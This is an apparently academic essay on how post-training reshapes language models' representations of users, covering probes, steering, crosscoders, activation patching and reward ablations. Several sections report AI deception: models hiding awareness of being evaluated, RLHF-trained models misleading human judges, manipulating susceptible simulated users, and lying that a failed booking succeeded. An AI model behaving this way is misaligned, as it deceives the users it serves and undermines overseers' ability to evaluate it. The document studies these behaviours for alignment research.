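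With this method, as with other ways of asking a model what it thinks, the model may form a view of the user's income only when asked about it. The activations would then contain the information needed to answer, but not necessarily a belief the model was already using. A text-only baseline would be useful here too, because the model's guesses may closely follow the user's wording.

Holmov and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B). OLMo 3's public checkpoints would allow a comparison with the base model, as long as the base model can answer the multiple-choice questions that produce the labels. If it can't, the labels could change after SFT because the model has learned to answer the questions, not because it models the user differently. One could instead use the post-trained model's guesses as labels for both checkpoints, which would test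 whether the base model already contains the information behind those guesses.

### The emotions of the other speaker

A model replying to an angry user has to keep the user's anger separate from the tone of its own reply. Anthropic studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 does this, using generated dialogues in which the emotions of the human and the AI assistant varied independently. For each of 171 emotions, the researchers extracted one direction for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other participant's.

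The two directions for the same emotion were nearly orthogonal, so the model represents "the person speaking is angry" and "the other person is angry" largely separately. However, the emotions were arranged similarly in both sets, with related emotions close together.

The directions weren't specific to particular roles. The direction for the human's emotion during the human's turn was very similar to the one for the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turn. When the researchers replaced the two roles with "Person 1" and "Person 2", they found much the same directions. This fits the imitation account, since a model that learned to follow conversations between characters in pretraining text could use the same directions for a user and an assistant. But the directions came from a post-trained model, so this similarity isn't direct evidence that they originated in pretraining.

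The direction for the other speaker is more interesting for human modelling because it carries information about the user while the model writes its reply. Anthropic notes that it also seems to carry some information about how the current speaker might react, so a probe based on it may mix the user's anger with the assistant's plan to calm the user down.

The study also measures how post-training changed the activation of its emotion vectors. But it derived these vectors from stories about characters, and they resemble the directions for the present speaker much more than those for the other speaker. At the start of a reply, their activation predicts the reply's emotional tone better than it matches the tone of the user's message. Changes in activation therefore can't show whether post-training changed how the model represents the user's emotions during a reply.

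The missing experiment is fairly simple. It would compare the other-speaker directions extracted from the base model with those extracted from the post-trained model on the same text. The text would be dialogues between two named people, a format that would have appeared in the base model's pretraining data.

### Evaluation awareness across the stages of OLMo 3

Heidari and colleagues did make a comparison of this kind for evaluation awareness. They started with 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluator, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Subtracting the activations for one version from those for the other and averaging over the pairs gives a direction:

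$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\big(a(\text{user}_i) - a(\text{evaluator}_i)\big)$$

A new prompt's probe score is the position of its activations along this direction. The researchers tested how well the probe separated real chats from the prompts of an honesty benchmark. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a random chat gets a more user-like score than a random benchmark prompt. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in all six models they tested, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

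For both sizes of OLMo 3, the base model already separated the two kinds of prompt. Separation improved with SFT and then changed little. Heidari and colleagues compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The base model's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with those of later checkpoints in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model. Among the SFT, DPO and final Think checkpoints, the similarity was at least 0.998.

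Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be almost perpendicular, so 0.72 is a strong resemblance. The representation evidently existed in some form before SFT. It is less certain that SFT changed it, because the researchers read the activations at the last token after applying the chat template. That token could be unfamiliar to the base model, which could explain both its lower accuracy and its different direction. Reading the activations at the end of the prompt's own text would test this.

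It's also uncertain how much the direction reflects evaluation. The chats and the benchmark prompts differ in topic, style and length, and a text-only classifier might separate them very well. Heidari and colleagues think these features are unlikely to dominate the direction, because the 16 pairs were matched on them. Random directions scored about 0.5, so the learned direction captures some difference that random ones don't, but this result doesn't identify the difference. In the OLMo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5 at several layers, where the probe tended to place the chats closer to the evaluator's side than the benchmark prompts.

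### When the probe and the model's statements disagree

The same study found almost no relation, prompt by prompt, between the probe scores and what the models said. The rank correlation between the probe scores and the AI judge's scores for stated awareness stayed below 0.19 in every model at every layer. In four of the six models, random directions reached a higher correlation than the probe did at any layer.

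These low correlations are less damning than they look, because tied scores limit how high they can go. In the 32B Think model, only 6.1% of replies scored above zero, so even a probe that ranked all of those replies above all the others would have a rank correlation of only about 0.41, calculated reply by reply. For the 7B Think model, the limit is about 0.31, and the probe reached 0.16. The random baseline for that model was 0.12, but that was the highest of ten sets of random directions, whereas the probe had only one set.

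All the prompts in this comparison also came from the honesty benchmark. A probe that is good at telling benchmark prompts from chats may still be unable to predict which benchmark prompts will make a model mention a test.

A more lenient judge avoided the problem of rare positives by scoring 57–67% of replies from the post-trained OLMo 3 checkpoints above zero. The probe still predicted its scores no better than a random direction did. But this judge mostly scored something other than mentions of evaluation. In a sample of 80 replies that it rated highly and the first judge rated zero, only four explicitly mentioned an evaluation, while the others mainly discussed the role or instructions in the prompt. So the evidence that the probe fails to predict statements is fairly consistent, but neither judge tested this very well.

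The training stages are easier to compare. The table sets the probe results for OLMo 3 32B beside the statements that Heidari and colleagues counted and those from Bharadwaj and Kirk's study of the same model:

| Change | Cosine between directions | Replies with any sign of awareness, Heidari and colleagues | Mentions of a test, Bharadwaj and Kirk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to SFT | 0.83 | 0.9% → 3.4% | About 15% in the base model, high during SFT |
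| SFT to DPO | At least 0.998 | 3.4% → 3.8% | Sharp drop |
| DPO to Think | At least 0.998 | 3.8% → 6.1% | About a 1.5-fold rise during RLVR |

During DPO and RLVR, the stages after SFT, the probe direction hardly moved, but how often the model made statements about tests changed a lot. This suggests that these stages changed how readily the model talks about tests more than how it represents the difference between a user and an evaluator. Laubrock's comparison of base and post-trained models showed a similar pattern, with large changes in what the models said and small changes in what probes could read.

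The cosine compares only the directions, though, so it would miss a checkpoint that places the same prompts further towards the evaluator's end of an unchanged direction. We could check for this by computing the probe scores of Bharadwaj and Kirk's 444 prompts at each checkpoint. If the average score moved towards the evaluator's end during RLVR, the rise in statements would partly reflect a change in the model's internal state. If the scores didn't change, a change in expression would be more likely.

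### Testing probes against a known answer

One model can mention being evaluated less often than another, yet identify evaluations more often when asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AISI tests of two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. The later question may itself have prompted the recognition, so these figures can't show what either model had represented during the task.

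Checking whether probes can detect a model's unstated awareness of being tested requires knowing which prompts the model took for tests. To get this information, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of AI models that add the sign § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning while still using the sign.

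They then tried to predict the sign from activations that came before it, using ten linear probes and two other kinds of method. Some of the probes came from the earlier work that supplied Heidari and colleagues' prompt pairs. None of the methods predicted the sign reliably, even though the model seemed to rely on fairly conspicuous cues.

This is a serious warning about probes for evaluation awareness, but it would be limited if retraining moved the representation. That may have happened, since the researchers built the probes on the original Qwen model and applied them to the retrained one. New probes built on the retrained model would test this, although they might only learn to detect the plan to write the sign.

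The sign may also reflect a narrower idea than "this is a test". When the system prompt said that the model belonged to the invented family, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to the MMLU exam questions but in only 5.0% of replies to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. When the system prompt added that the interaction was an evaluation, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%. Without that addition, the model seems to have used the sign mostly for prompts that look like exam questions. A probe for whether the model is talking to an evaluator could fail to detect that resemblance and still detect something real, though some of the ten probes had been trained on reasoning that specifically mentioned test questions.

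## Testing whether tuning added a feature or began to use an old one

A probe can show that a base model carries information about a person, but the model may not use it. Suppose a probe reads a user's irritation equally well from a base model and its post-trained version, but only the post-trained model apologises. Post-training may have connected an existing feature to the output, which would be redirection. It may instead have created a new feature that triggers the apology, while the feature the probe reads remains unused. The probe would be equally accurate in both cases, so we have to intervene on the models or compare their features directly to tell which happened.

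### Moving a probe from one checkpoint to another

Applying a probe trained on one checkpoint to another, without changing it, tests whether both models encode the information in the same direction. For Noor's belief about the milk, we would test the base model's probe on the post-trained model and the post-trained model's probe on the base model, using new stories each time.

When an unchanged probe fails, post-training may only have rotated the activations, so that a base activation $a$ becomes roughly $Ra$. We can correct for this by replacing the probe's weights $w$ with $Rw$, because $(Rw)\cdot(Ra) = w\cdot a$. To estimate $R$, we can run a lot of ordinary text through both models and find the rotation that best maps the base model's activations onto the tuned model's. We shouldn't use the test stories for this, because $R$ has enough free parameters to match each story's two activations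 individually. If the rotated probe works, post-training kept the information and changed its format.

A shift in scores can also make a probe fail. Suppose that in the base model, the probe gives a score of 1 to statements Noor believes and −1 to the others, and post-training adds 3 to both. The probe now labels every statement as believed and its accuracy falls to 50%, although it still ranks the believed statements above the others. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it would show that the information survived.

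When a base model rarely shows a behaviour, there may be too few examples to train a probe on. In their work on misleading cues, Gupta and colleagues took the labels from a post-trained model instead. They noted which cued questions led that model to switch away from its correct answer, gave the base model the same prompts, and looked for a direction in the base model's activations that separated those questions from the rest. Because some questions are easier to get wrong, they repeated this without the cues and subtracted the result.

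In four of the five base models, the cues raised the AUROC by an average of only 0.01 to 0.09. In the fifth, Qwen2.5, which was also the exception in the behavioural tests, they lowered it slightly. The effect before post-training was clearest for the user's suggested answer, the only cue that states a user's opinion. With that cue, the base models had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.54 without it, and the post-trained models reached 0.83. For five other cues, such as misleading worked examples, the base models averaged 0.54 with the cue and 0.52 without.

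The gap in this test can be small even if the base model represents the cue. The base model could represent "the user thinks it's B" equally well on every cued prompt, including those where the post-trained model didn't adopt the user's answer, and the probe would then have no difference to detect. A null result means only that the probe could not find what determines *when* the post-trained model adopts the user's answer.

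### Steering both checkpoints along the same direction

To test whether a feature affects the output, we can add its direction $v$ to both models' activations as they run. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $h$ is the activation at one layer and $\mu$ is the average length of such activations in the model being steered. The coefficient $c$ sets the size of the push relative to that length. Without $\mu$, a push of length 5 would be half the size of a typical activation in a model where they have length 10, but a twentieth where they have length 100.

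We then compare the two models on the same prompts at several strengths and repeat this with random directions of the same length. If $v$ changes only the post-trained model's behaviour, post-training probably connected the direction to the output.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a good example of tuning that began to use an old feature, though it involves backtracking rather than human modelling. A reasoning model backtracks when it writes something like "Wait" and tries another approach. They ran reasoning texts through the base model of Llama 3.1 8B, averaged its activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, and subtracted the average over all the text. Steering a reasoning model trained from this base along the resulting direction made it backtrack more. A direction computed from the reasoning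 model's own activations worked about as well, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither direction made the base model backtrack.

The measurement may also have missed a response in the base model, because it counted the words "wait" and "hmm", and a base model may backtrack without using them. Random noise also made the reasoning model write "Wait" more often, though the direction had a larger effect. And the direction was active in many places where no backtracking followed, so Ward and colleagues think it is only one part of the mechanism.

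A steering test that finds no effect may have used the wrong layer or too weak a push. But a large enough push in almost any direction changes what a model writes, so we can't interpret the effect if the text becomes incoherent or if random directions change it in the same way. Yang and colleagues built their sycophancy directions from pairs of texts that differed only in the final answer letter. With a direction like that, we should also swap the letters and see whether the push still moves the model towards the user's opinion or just towards "A".

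### Directions from early pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues used steering to track four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. A base model doesn't reliably follow an instruction to be sycophantic, so they described a character called Alex with the trait and had the model continue the text. They did the same for the opposite trait, kept the coherent continuations that showed the intended trait, and took the difference between the two average activations.

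Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although the one for humour was still weak when pretraining ended. Directions from the base model's early checkpoints also steered the model after SFT, DPO and RLVR. Results were qualitatively similar in another model, Apertus 8B. Post-training therefore didn't have to create these directions.

The early directions differed from the later ones, however, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the direction for the same trait at the end of pretraining. A push of length 1 along such an early direction moves the activation about 0.3 along the later direction and about 0.95 at right angles to it. The movement along the later direction may account for the whole steering effect, which one could test by removing that component from the early direction and steering with the rest.

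Steering along the sycophancy direction had less effect after DPO than after SFT, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues interpret this as suppression. But they measured the effect as the rise in a score that runs from 0 to 100, and if a model is already agreeable, its score has less room to rise. Reporting the scores with and without steering would show whether this limit made the effect look smaller after DPO.

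The direction separates text that agrees with someone regardless of the facts from text that doesn't. This is the bigger limitation for human modelling, because a model could write either kind without working out what a particular user believes or wants.

### Why two studies of base models reached different conclusions

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining forms these traits and post-training only adjusts their strength, while the cue study by Gupta and colleagues attributes susceptibility to cues mostly to post-training. They tested different things:

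| | Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues, cue study |
|---|---|---|
| What the direction separates | Text with a trait from text with its opposite | Questions on which the post-trained model gave in from those on which it held firm |
| Source of the labels | The base model's own text | The post-trained model's answers |
| Activations | Average over the text the model wrote | Last token of the prompt |
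| Test of the base model's direction | Steering the post-trained model | Reading the base model's activations |
| Cosine similarity | About 0.3, from early to late pretraining | 0.04 to 0.10 in four families, from base to post-trained model |

Both studies found some trace in base models and found that post-training changed the models' behaviour. Their results are compatible if pretraining teaches a model what agreement looks like and post-training largely determines when it agrees. In OLMo 2, most of the change from post-training had happened by the end of SFT, when the cue directions already had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 with those in the final model.

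The cosines of 0.04 to 0.10 are weak evidence that post-training rotated the directions. When a probe does barely better than chance, much of its direction is noise, and a noisy direction has a low cosine with any other direction. Steering the post-trained models along the base models' cue directions would be a more direct comparison with the persona study.

The prompt format is another problem. A follow-up paper, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), found that four of six base models rarely answered correctly in the chat template, so they had few correct answers to give up. In plain text, base models often gave in to cues. On questions that both the base and post-trained versions answered correctly, post-training made four of the six models give in less. It raised the rate only in OLMo 2, from 33% to 43%, and that rise was not statistically significant when the researchers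 scored generated text. This largely overturns the earlier finding that most base models hardly ever follow cues. It may also explain part of the weak signal in the base models' activations, since the earlier study gave them the same prompts as the post-trained models.

### Copying activations between models

Copying activations from one model into another tests whether the second model can use the first's processing. We run the same prompt through both models, replace the second model's activations at a chosen layer and token with the first's, and let the second model finish running. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced this method as cross-model activation patching. It reports that the base model's mechanism for tracking entities in a text persisted in three fine-tuned models and worked the same way, but performed better.

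The direction of copying matters:

| Copy | If the receiver shows the behaviour | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Base to post-trained | The base model's activations contain enough for the post-trained model to work with | The base model may lack the information, or store it in another format |
| Post-trained to base | The rest of the base model can already turn these activations into the behaviour | Post-training may have changed the later steps, or the format |

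Copying all of the base model's activations for the irritated user's message into the post-trained model can be inconclusive. If the post-trained model still apologises, it may have inferred the irritation again from the words, which those activations also carry. A sharper test starts with a calm message and copies in only the base model's irritation component, measured along the probe's direction on an irritated message. If the post-trained model now apologises, it is responding to a feature the base model already had.

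Copying too little of a fine-tuned model's activations can also mislead. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying the activations in one chosen subspace raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying them along the directions where the two models differed most raised it to 73.0%. From the first result alone, the researchers could have wrongly concluded that the improvement was not in that layer's activations, when they had only copied the wrong part of them.

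Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, copied in both directions for 12 behaviours, including agreement with users' false claims about geography. A language model stores keys and values for every earlier token, which it consults as it writes. They swapped these stores between instruction-tuned models and further fine-tuned copies, so their starting models were not base models in the sense used here. Some of the results were:

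| | Fine-tuned copy loses the behaviour with the starting model's store | Fine-tuned copy keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model shows the behaviour with the fine-tuned copy's store | Replying in German, refusing, sycophancy | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
| Starting model doesn't show it | Misalignment in Qwen, if the last prompt token is left out | Extracting data, parsing sentences |

Sycophancy thus depended mostly on how the fine-tuned model had processed the preceding text, and the starting model could already use the results of that processing to produce sycophantic replies. The effect was generally larger when the researchers also copied the store for the reply as the model wrote it. They used light fine-tuning, and models trained with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning seemed to rely less on the store.

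When a copy fails, researchers should also check whether it damaged the model's output. In one parsing task, 17% to 41% of the fine-tuned models' outputs got stuck in repetition loops when the models used the starting model's store, so a low score there doesn't show that they needed their own activations for parsing.

Researchers can also copy weights from one model to another. *Weight Patching* (2026) explains that copying activations shows where information takes effect while the model runs, which may not be where training changed the model. *Many Biases, One Circuit* found eight attention heads that carried most of the effect of four kinds of cue in three of five post-trained models. Giving some of these heads the base model's weights barely changed how often the post-trained models gave in to the cues, so the change from training must lie largely outside the copied weights.

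In the chat template, training the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with a misleading cue, was enough to make it give in to such cues about as often as the full SFT model. Steering the base model by adding one direction, the average difference between the SFT and base models' activations at an early layer, had a similar effect. The steered model chose the wrong suggested option on 87% of test questions, compared with 78% for the SFT model. But without the cue it answered only 40% correctly, against 79%, so steering had also made it worse at the questions.

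The final RLVR stage then strengthened the cues' effect in 12 of 13 comparisons. For suggested answers in Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns in six middle layers between the checkpoints before and after this stage. The swap moved each checkpoint 61% to 73% of the way to the other's level, while swapping random sets of layers outside the relevant parts moved it less than 30%. RLVR seems to have amplified an existing mechanism, but that mechanism isn't clearly human modelling, because the same heads also respond to irrelevant facts and wrong worked examples.

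### Crosscoders

The tests so far need a feature to start from. A crosscoder searches for features in both models at once. It learns a dictionary of "latents", each of which is meant to stand for one concept and has its own direction in each model. For a text, the crosscoder calculates how strongly each latent $j$ fires, $f_j \geq 0$, and uses the same strengths to rebuild both models' activations:

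$$\tilde h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

"Chat" here means the post-trained model, and the $b$ terms are constants. The standard version minimises the errors plus a penalty that keeps the number of active latents small:

$$\lVert h^{\text{base}} - \tilde h^{\text{base}}\rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{chat}} - \tilde h^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$$

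Because a latent's two directions can differ, a feature that post-training rotated can still count as shared. To call a feature new, researchers compare the directions' lengths:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

A value of 0.5 means equal lengths, and 1 means the latent has no direction in the base model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) label latents as shared between 0.4 and 0.6 and as chat-only at 0.9 or above. They also show that the standard penalty produces many false chat-only labels, for two reasons.

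One is shrinkage, in which the crosscoder's penalty on length makes the learned lengths too small. Suppose a latent fires with strength 1, and its true length is 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. For a true length $s$, the learned length $d$ minimises $(s-d)^2 + \lambda d$, so it is $s - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the learned lengths are 0.6 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The true $\Delta$ is 0.8, but the crosscoder gives 1, so the feature looks new even though the base model already has it.

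The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that always fire together, which makes the concept look new. The penalty does not discourage this. One shared latent with length 1 in both models adds $\lambda f(1+1)$ to the penalty, and the two separate latents add $\lambda(f + f)$, which is the same amount.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly chat-only latent and find the multiple of its chat direction, scaled by $f_j$, that best fits the base model's activations. They divide this by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 suggests that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models have it. Applying the test separately to what the crosscoder reconstructed and what it missed shows whether splitting or shrinkage caused the error.

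In Gemma 2 2B, 3,176 of the standard crosscoder's latents looked chat-only, but most of them failed this test. A method called BatchTopK addresses the problem by dropping the penalty and keeping only the most active latents in each batch of text. This removes the pressure to shorten a direction, and a split concept now takes up two of the limited places for active latents instead of one. Most of the chat-only latents from this version passed the test.

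They also affected the chat model's behaviour. The researchers inserted the base model's activations into the chat model and added back some of the latents. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta$, the top half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's normal predictions near the start of a reply, while the bottom half closed only 6%. In the standard version, $\Delta$ didn't identify the important latents.

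Some of the chat-only latents concern the user. One fires when the user states something false, and others respond to missing user information or to jokes. Post-training may have taught Gemma to detect users' mistakes, or the first latent may simply fire on any false sentence, whoever said it. To help separate these possibilities, researchers could give the model the same false sentence as a user's belief, as a character's belief, and as a line the user quotes in order to reject it.

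Even a genuine chat-only latent may not represent a new feature. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that post-training created from an old one that now fires in different places. About 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on chat-template markers. The base model may already carry the same information a few tokens earlier, and a probe could look for it there.

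### Reward in a neutral maze

Training a model specifically for an experiment gives researchers more control over what it could have learned. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models in a maze of emoji chosen to have no emotional associations. Moving to a ruler earned a reward, moving to a card index brought a punishment, and moving to a receipt was neutral. They extracted one direction from the trained models for moves that led to reward and another for moves that led to punishment. They also swapped the rewarded and punished emoji in some runs, and the main effects remained.

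The punishment direction aligned with negative emotion concepts, and steering along it made models report negative states, doubt themselves, refuse and backtrack excessively. The reward direction did roughly the opposite. Both directions had these effects even on models that had never been trained on the maze, including one that had only been pretrained. The researchers conclude that the maze training made use of an existing axis for how well things are going for the model, relative to its goals.

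The two directions were nearly opposite, but this could have been an artefact of the subtraction. Each direction was the average activation for one outcome minus the average for the other two. If the three averages were equally far apart, this method would give a cosine of −0.5. Han and colleagues therefore also computed each direction by subtracting only the neutral average. Equally spaced averages would then give a cosine of +0.5, but the directions were still nearly opposite.

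The conference version of *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* adds that the effects largely persisted when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning, so the axis is not specific to training with reward. The axis also concerns the model's own success rather than anyone else's state of mind, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning recruits existing models of people.

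To apply this design to human modelling, one could train a model to choose between neutral symbols for a fictional reader who likes one of them, swap the symbols in half the runs, and extract a direction for the reader's approval. If applying that direction to the base model changed what it wrote about other people's opinions, the training would have begun to use a feature that was already there. But if the reader's approval always brought a reward, the direction would mix approval with the model's own success. The experiment would therefore need some trials in which the reader approves but the model gets no reward, and others in which the reader disapproves but the model is rewarded.

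## Changing or removing the reward

The most direct test of the instrumental account is a reward ablation, which repeats a reinforcement-learning run with one part of the reward removed, replaced or randomised. The starting model, prompts, optimiser and number of updates stay the same. If a behaviour grows just as much without the human judge, the judge wasn't needed for it. The OLMo 3 models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model come close to this design, but their prompts differed as well as their rewards.

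### The arms

Take the coding model that plays down a failed test in its summary for a reviewer. We could train a copy of it with each of these rewards:

| Arm | What earns reward | Compare with | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A coin flip | No training | Seeing the prompts and being updated at all |
| Format only | The required layout | Random | Learning the layout |
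| Checked correctness | A summary that matches the test log | Format only | Doing the task better |
| Human approval | The rating of the reviewer described in the prompt | Checked correctness | What people reward beyond correctness, including their mistakes |
| Shuffled reviewers | The rating of a randomly chosen reviewer | Human approval | Working out what this particular reviewer likes |
| Full reward | Everything the developer used | The full reward without approval | What approval adds to the real mixture |

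The four arms below "format only" should also reward the layout, or the comparisons would mix it with the rest.

In the shuffled arm, modelling the individual reviewer can't raise the reward. Suppose half the prompts describe a reviewer who likes confidence and half describe one who likes caution. If one of the two is picked at random to give each rating, the description no longer predicts the rating. The model can still earn more by writing what reviewers like on average, so this arm doesn't remove the incentive to model people in general. Replacing the ratings with a reliable check of correctness would remove that incentive too.

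People usually prefer correct answers, so comparing approval with correctness is most informative on prompts where the two conflict. The last row is needed because parts of a reward can interact. For example, adding approval to correctness might change little, while removing approval from the developer's mixture changes a lot.

### Why a random reward is needed

A reward decided by a coin flip has no covariance with anything in the reply, so by the earlier formula it shouldn't make any behaviour more common. Shao and colleagues found an exception in 2025. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. Without the random-reward comparison, one would have credited the whole 29.1 points to rewarding correct answers, although random rewards produced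 a gain nearly three quarters as large.

Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on a newer benchmark. One explanation is that Qwen had seen the older benchmark in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also favours memorisation as the explanation, and reports that even rewarding incorrect answers substantially raised accuracy for Qwen3-8B but not for Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo 2 7B.

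Another explanation is clipping, a rule in common algorithms that stops an update from changing a token's probability by more than a set fraction. With a limit of 20%, a token at 1% can't be pushed past 1.2%. A token at 90% can't rise by 20% anyway, so the rule never limits its increases. Random rewards could therefore push the model towards what it already tends to write, which for Qwen includes code-style reasoning that helps with mathematics. Other researchers think this bias is too small to matter and attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model. As *Checking the Checkers* notes, the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models, so the question is still open.

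Some of the gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen base models did much worse with the official chat template, so a score measured with that template before reinforcement learning probably understates what the model could already do.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2 on the same stored replies with the same random rewards, in 16 paired runs of 500 updates. The outcomes still differed between the checkpoints, so the difference can't be explained by which replies happened to be rewarded. Prompts made of random tokens, with no cue about the task, led to little improvement, so exposure to the task seems to matter even when the reward is random.

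For human modelling, suppose a model tailors 10% of its replies before training, 34% after training on approval and 26% after training on random rewards. Approval itself then accounts for only 8 of the 24 points gained. Models respond so differently to random rewards that each starting model needs its own random-reward run. The best way to produce the random rewards is to shuffle the real ones among the replies, which keeps their average and spread the same.

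### Rewarding approval instead of correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared which model outputs people approved of with which were correct. It used two models that are now old. A fine-tuned Llama 2 7B answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote programs for hard algorithmic problems. People judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning on 250 questions per task. Thirty-five readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 programming students had ten minutes to judge each program.

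| Reward in training | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model for the reading task | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reward model for general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passing a problem's two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The instrumental account predicts this difference.

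The programming result is weaker evidence of human modelling than it looks, because the reward didn't use human judgments. The researchers rewarded the model for passing simple tests because they had noticed that students mostly checked programs with a few such tests. After training, the model's incorrect programs often passed all three to five tests that a student wrote. A model could achieve this by learning to handle easy inputs, without inferring anything about students. So a model that misleads people more often after training has not necessarily learned to model them.

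The reading result has a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant portion of the findings. The reward model for the reading task received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could reward a plausible argument without being able to check it against the text. The code also cut the stories given to the model being trained so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question.

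Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. In a forum version of the critique, they say they don't question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. The reading experiment still shows what can happen when plausibility is almost the only thing a model can improve, but it is poor evidence about RLHF with a judge who can check the answer.

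### Learning which users to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found strong effects of rewarding approval. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a 2024 model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They repeatedly collected conversations with the latest version of the model and trained it on the ratings using KTO, which doesn't need pairs of replies.

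In one setting, simulated users talked to a chatbot therapist about problems such as a temptation to use drugs. Some gave a thumbs-up when the model encouraged them, while others preferred sound advice. The conversation included background that hinted at the type of user, such as that the person was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them and to treat everyone else appropriately. The effect didn't depend on describing those users as gullible.

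A small calculation shows why this is better evidence of human modelling than a general rise in flattery. Suppose encouragement earns 1 more than good advice from the susceptible users and 1 less from the others. A model that encourages everyone changes its average reward by

$$0.02 \times 1 - 0.98 \times 1 = -0.96$$

A model that encourages only the susceptible users gains 0.02. The behaviour therefore increases the reward only if the model can tell the two groups apart and acts on the difference.

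The shuffled arm would complete this test. It would still reward encouragement in 2% of conversations, but would choose them at random, so that nothing in the background predicted the reward. If targeting then disappeared, the link between traits and ratings must have been its cause. If some targeting remained, the model may have been responding to gullible-sounding users in a way that any training would strengthen.

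The original experiment doesn't show that the reward taught the model to recognise susceptible people. The starting model may already have been able to sort them, in which case the reward changed how the model used that ability. Asking the starting model to sort the same users, or probing it for the distinction, would help show whether it could.

Williams and colleagues also changed the reward signal by using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a booking task, the model's booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The model originally learned to lie that the booking had succeeded, but with the filter it learned to talk the user out of booking. This fits the instrumental account's prediction that behaviour will depend on what each judge fails to detect.

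The researchers also mixed in safety data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't distinguish the model trained with 2% susceptible users from the starting model. Anyone comparing reward arms should therefore test them on prompts like those in training, including prompts from the rare kinds of user, and report results for each kind of user separately.

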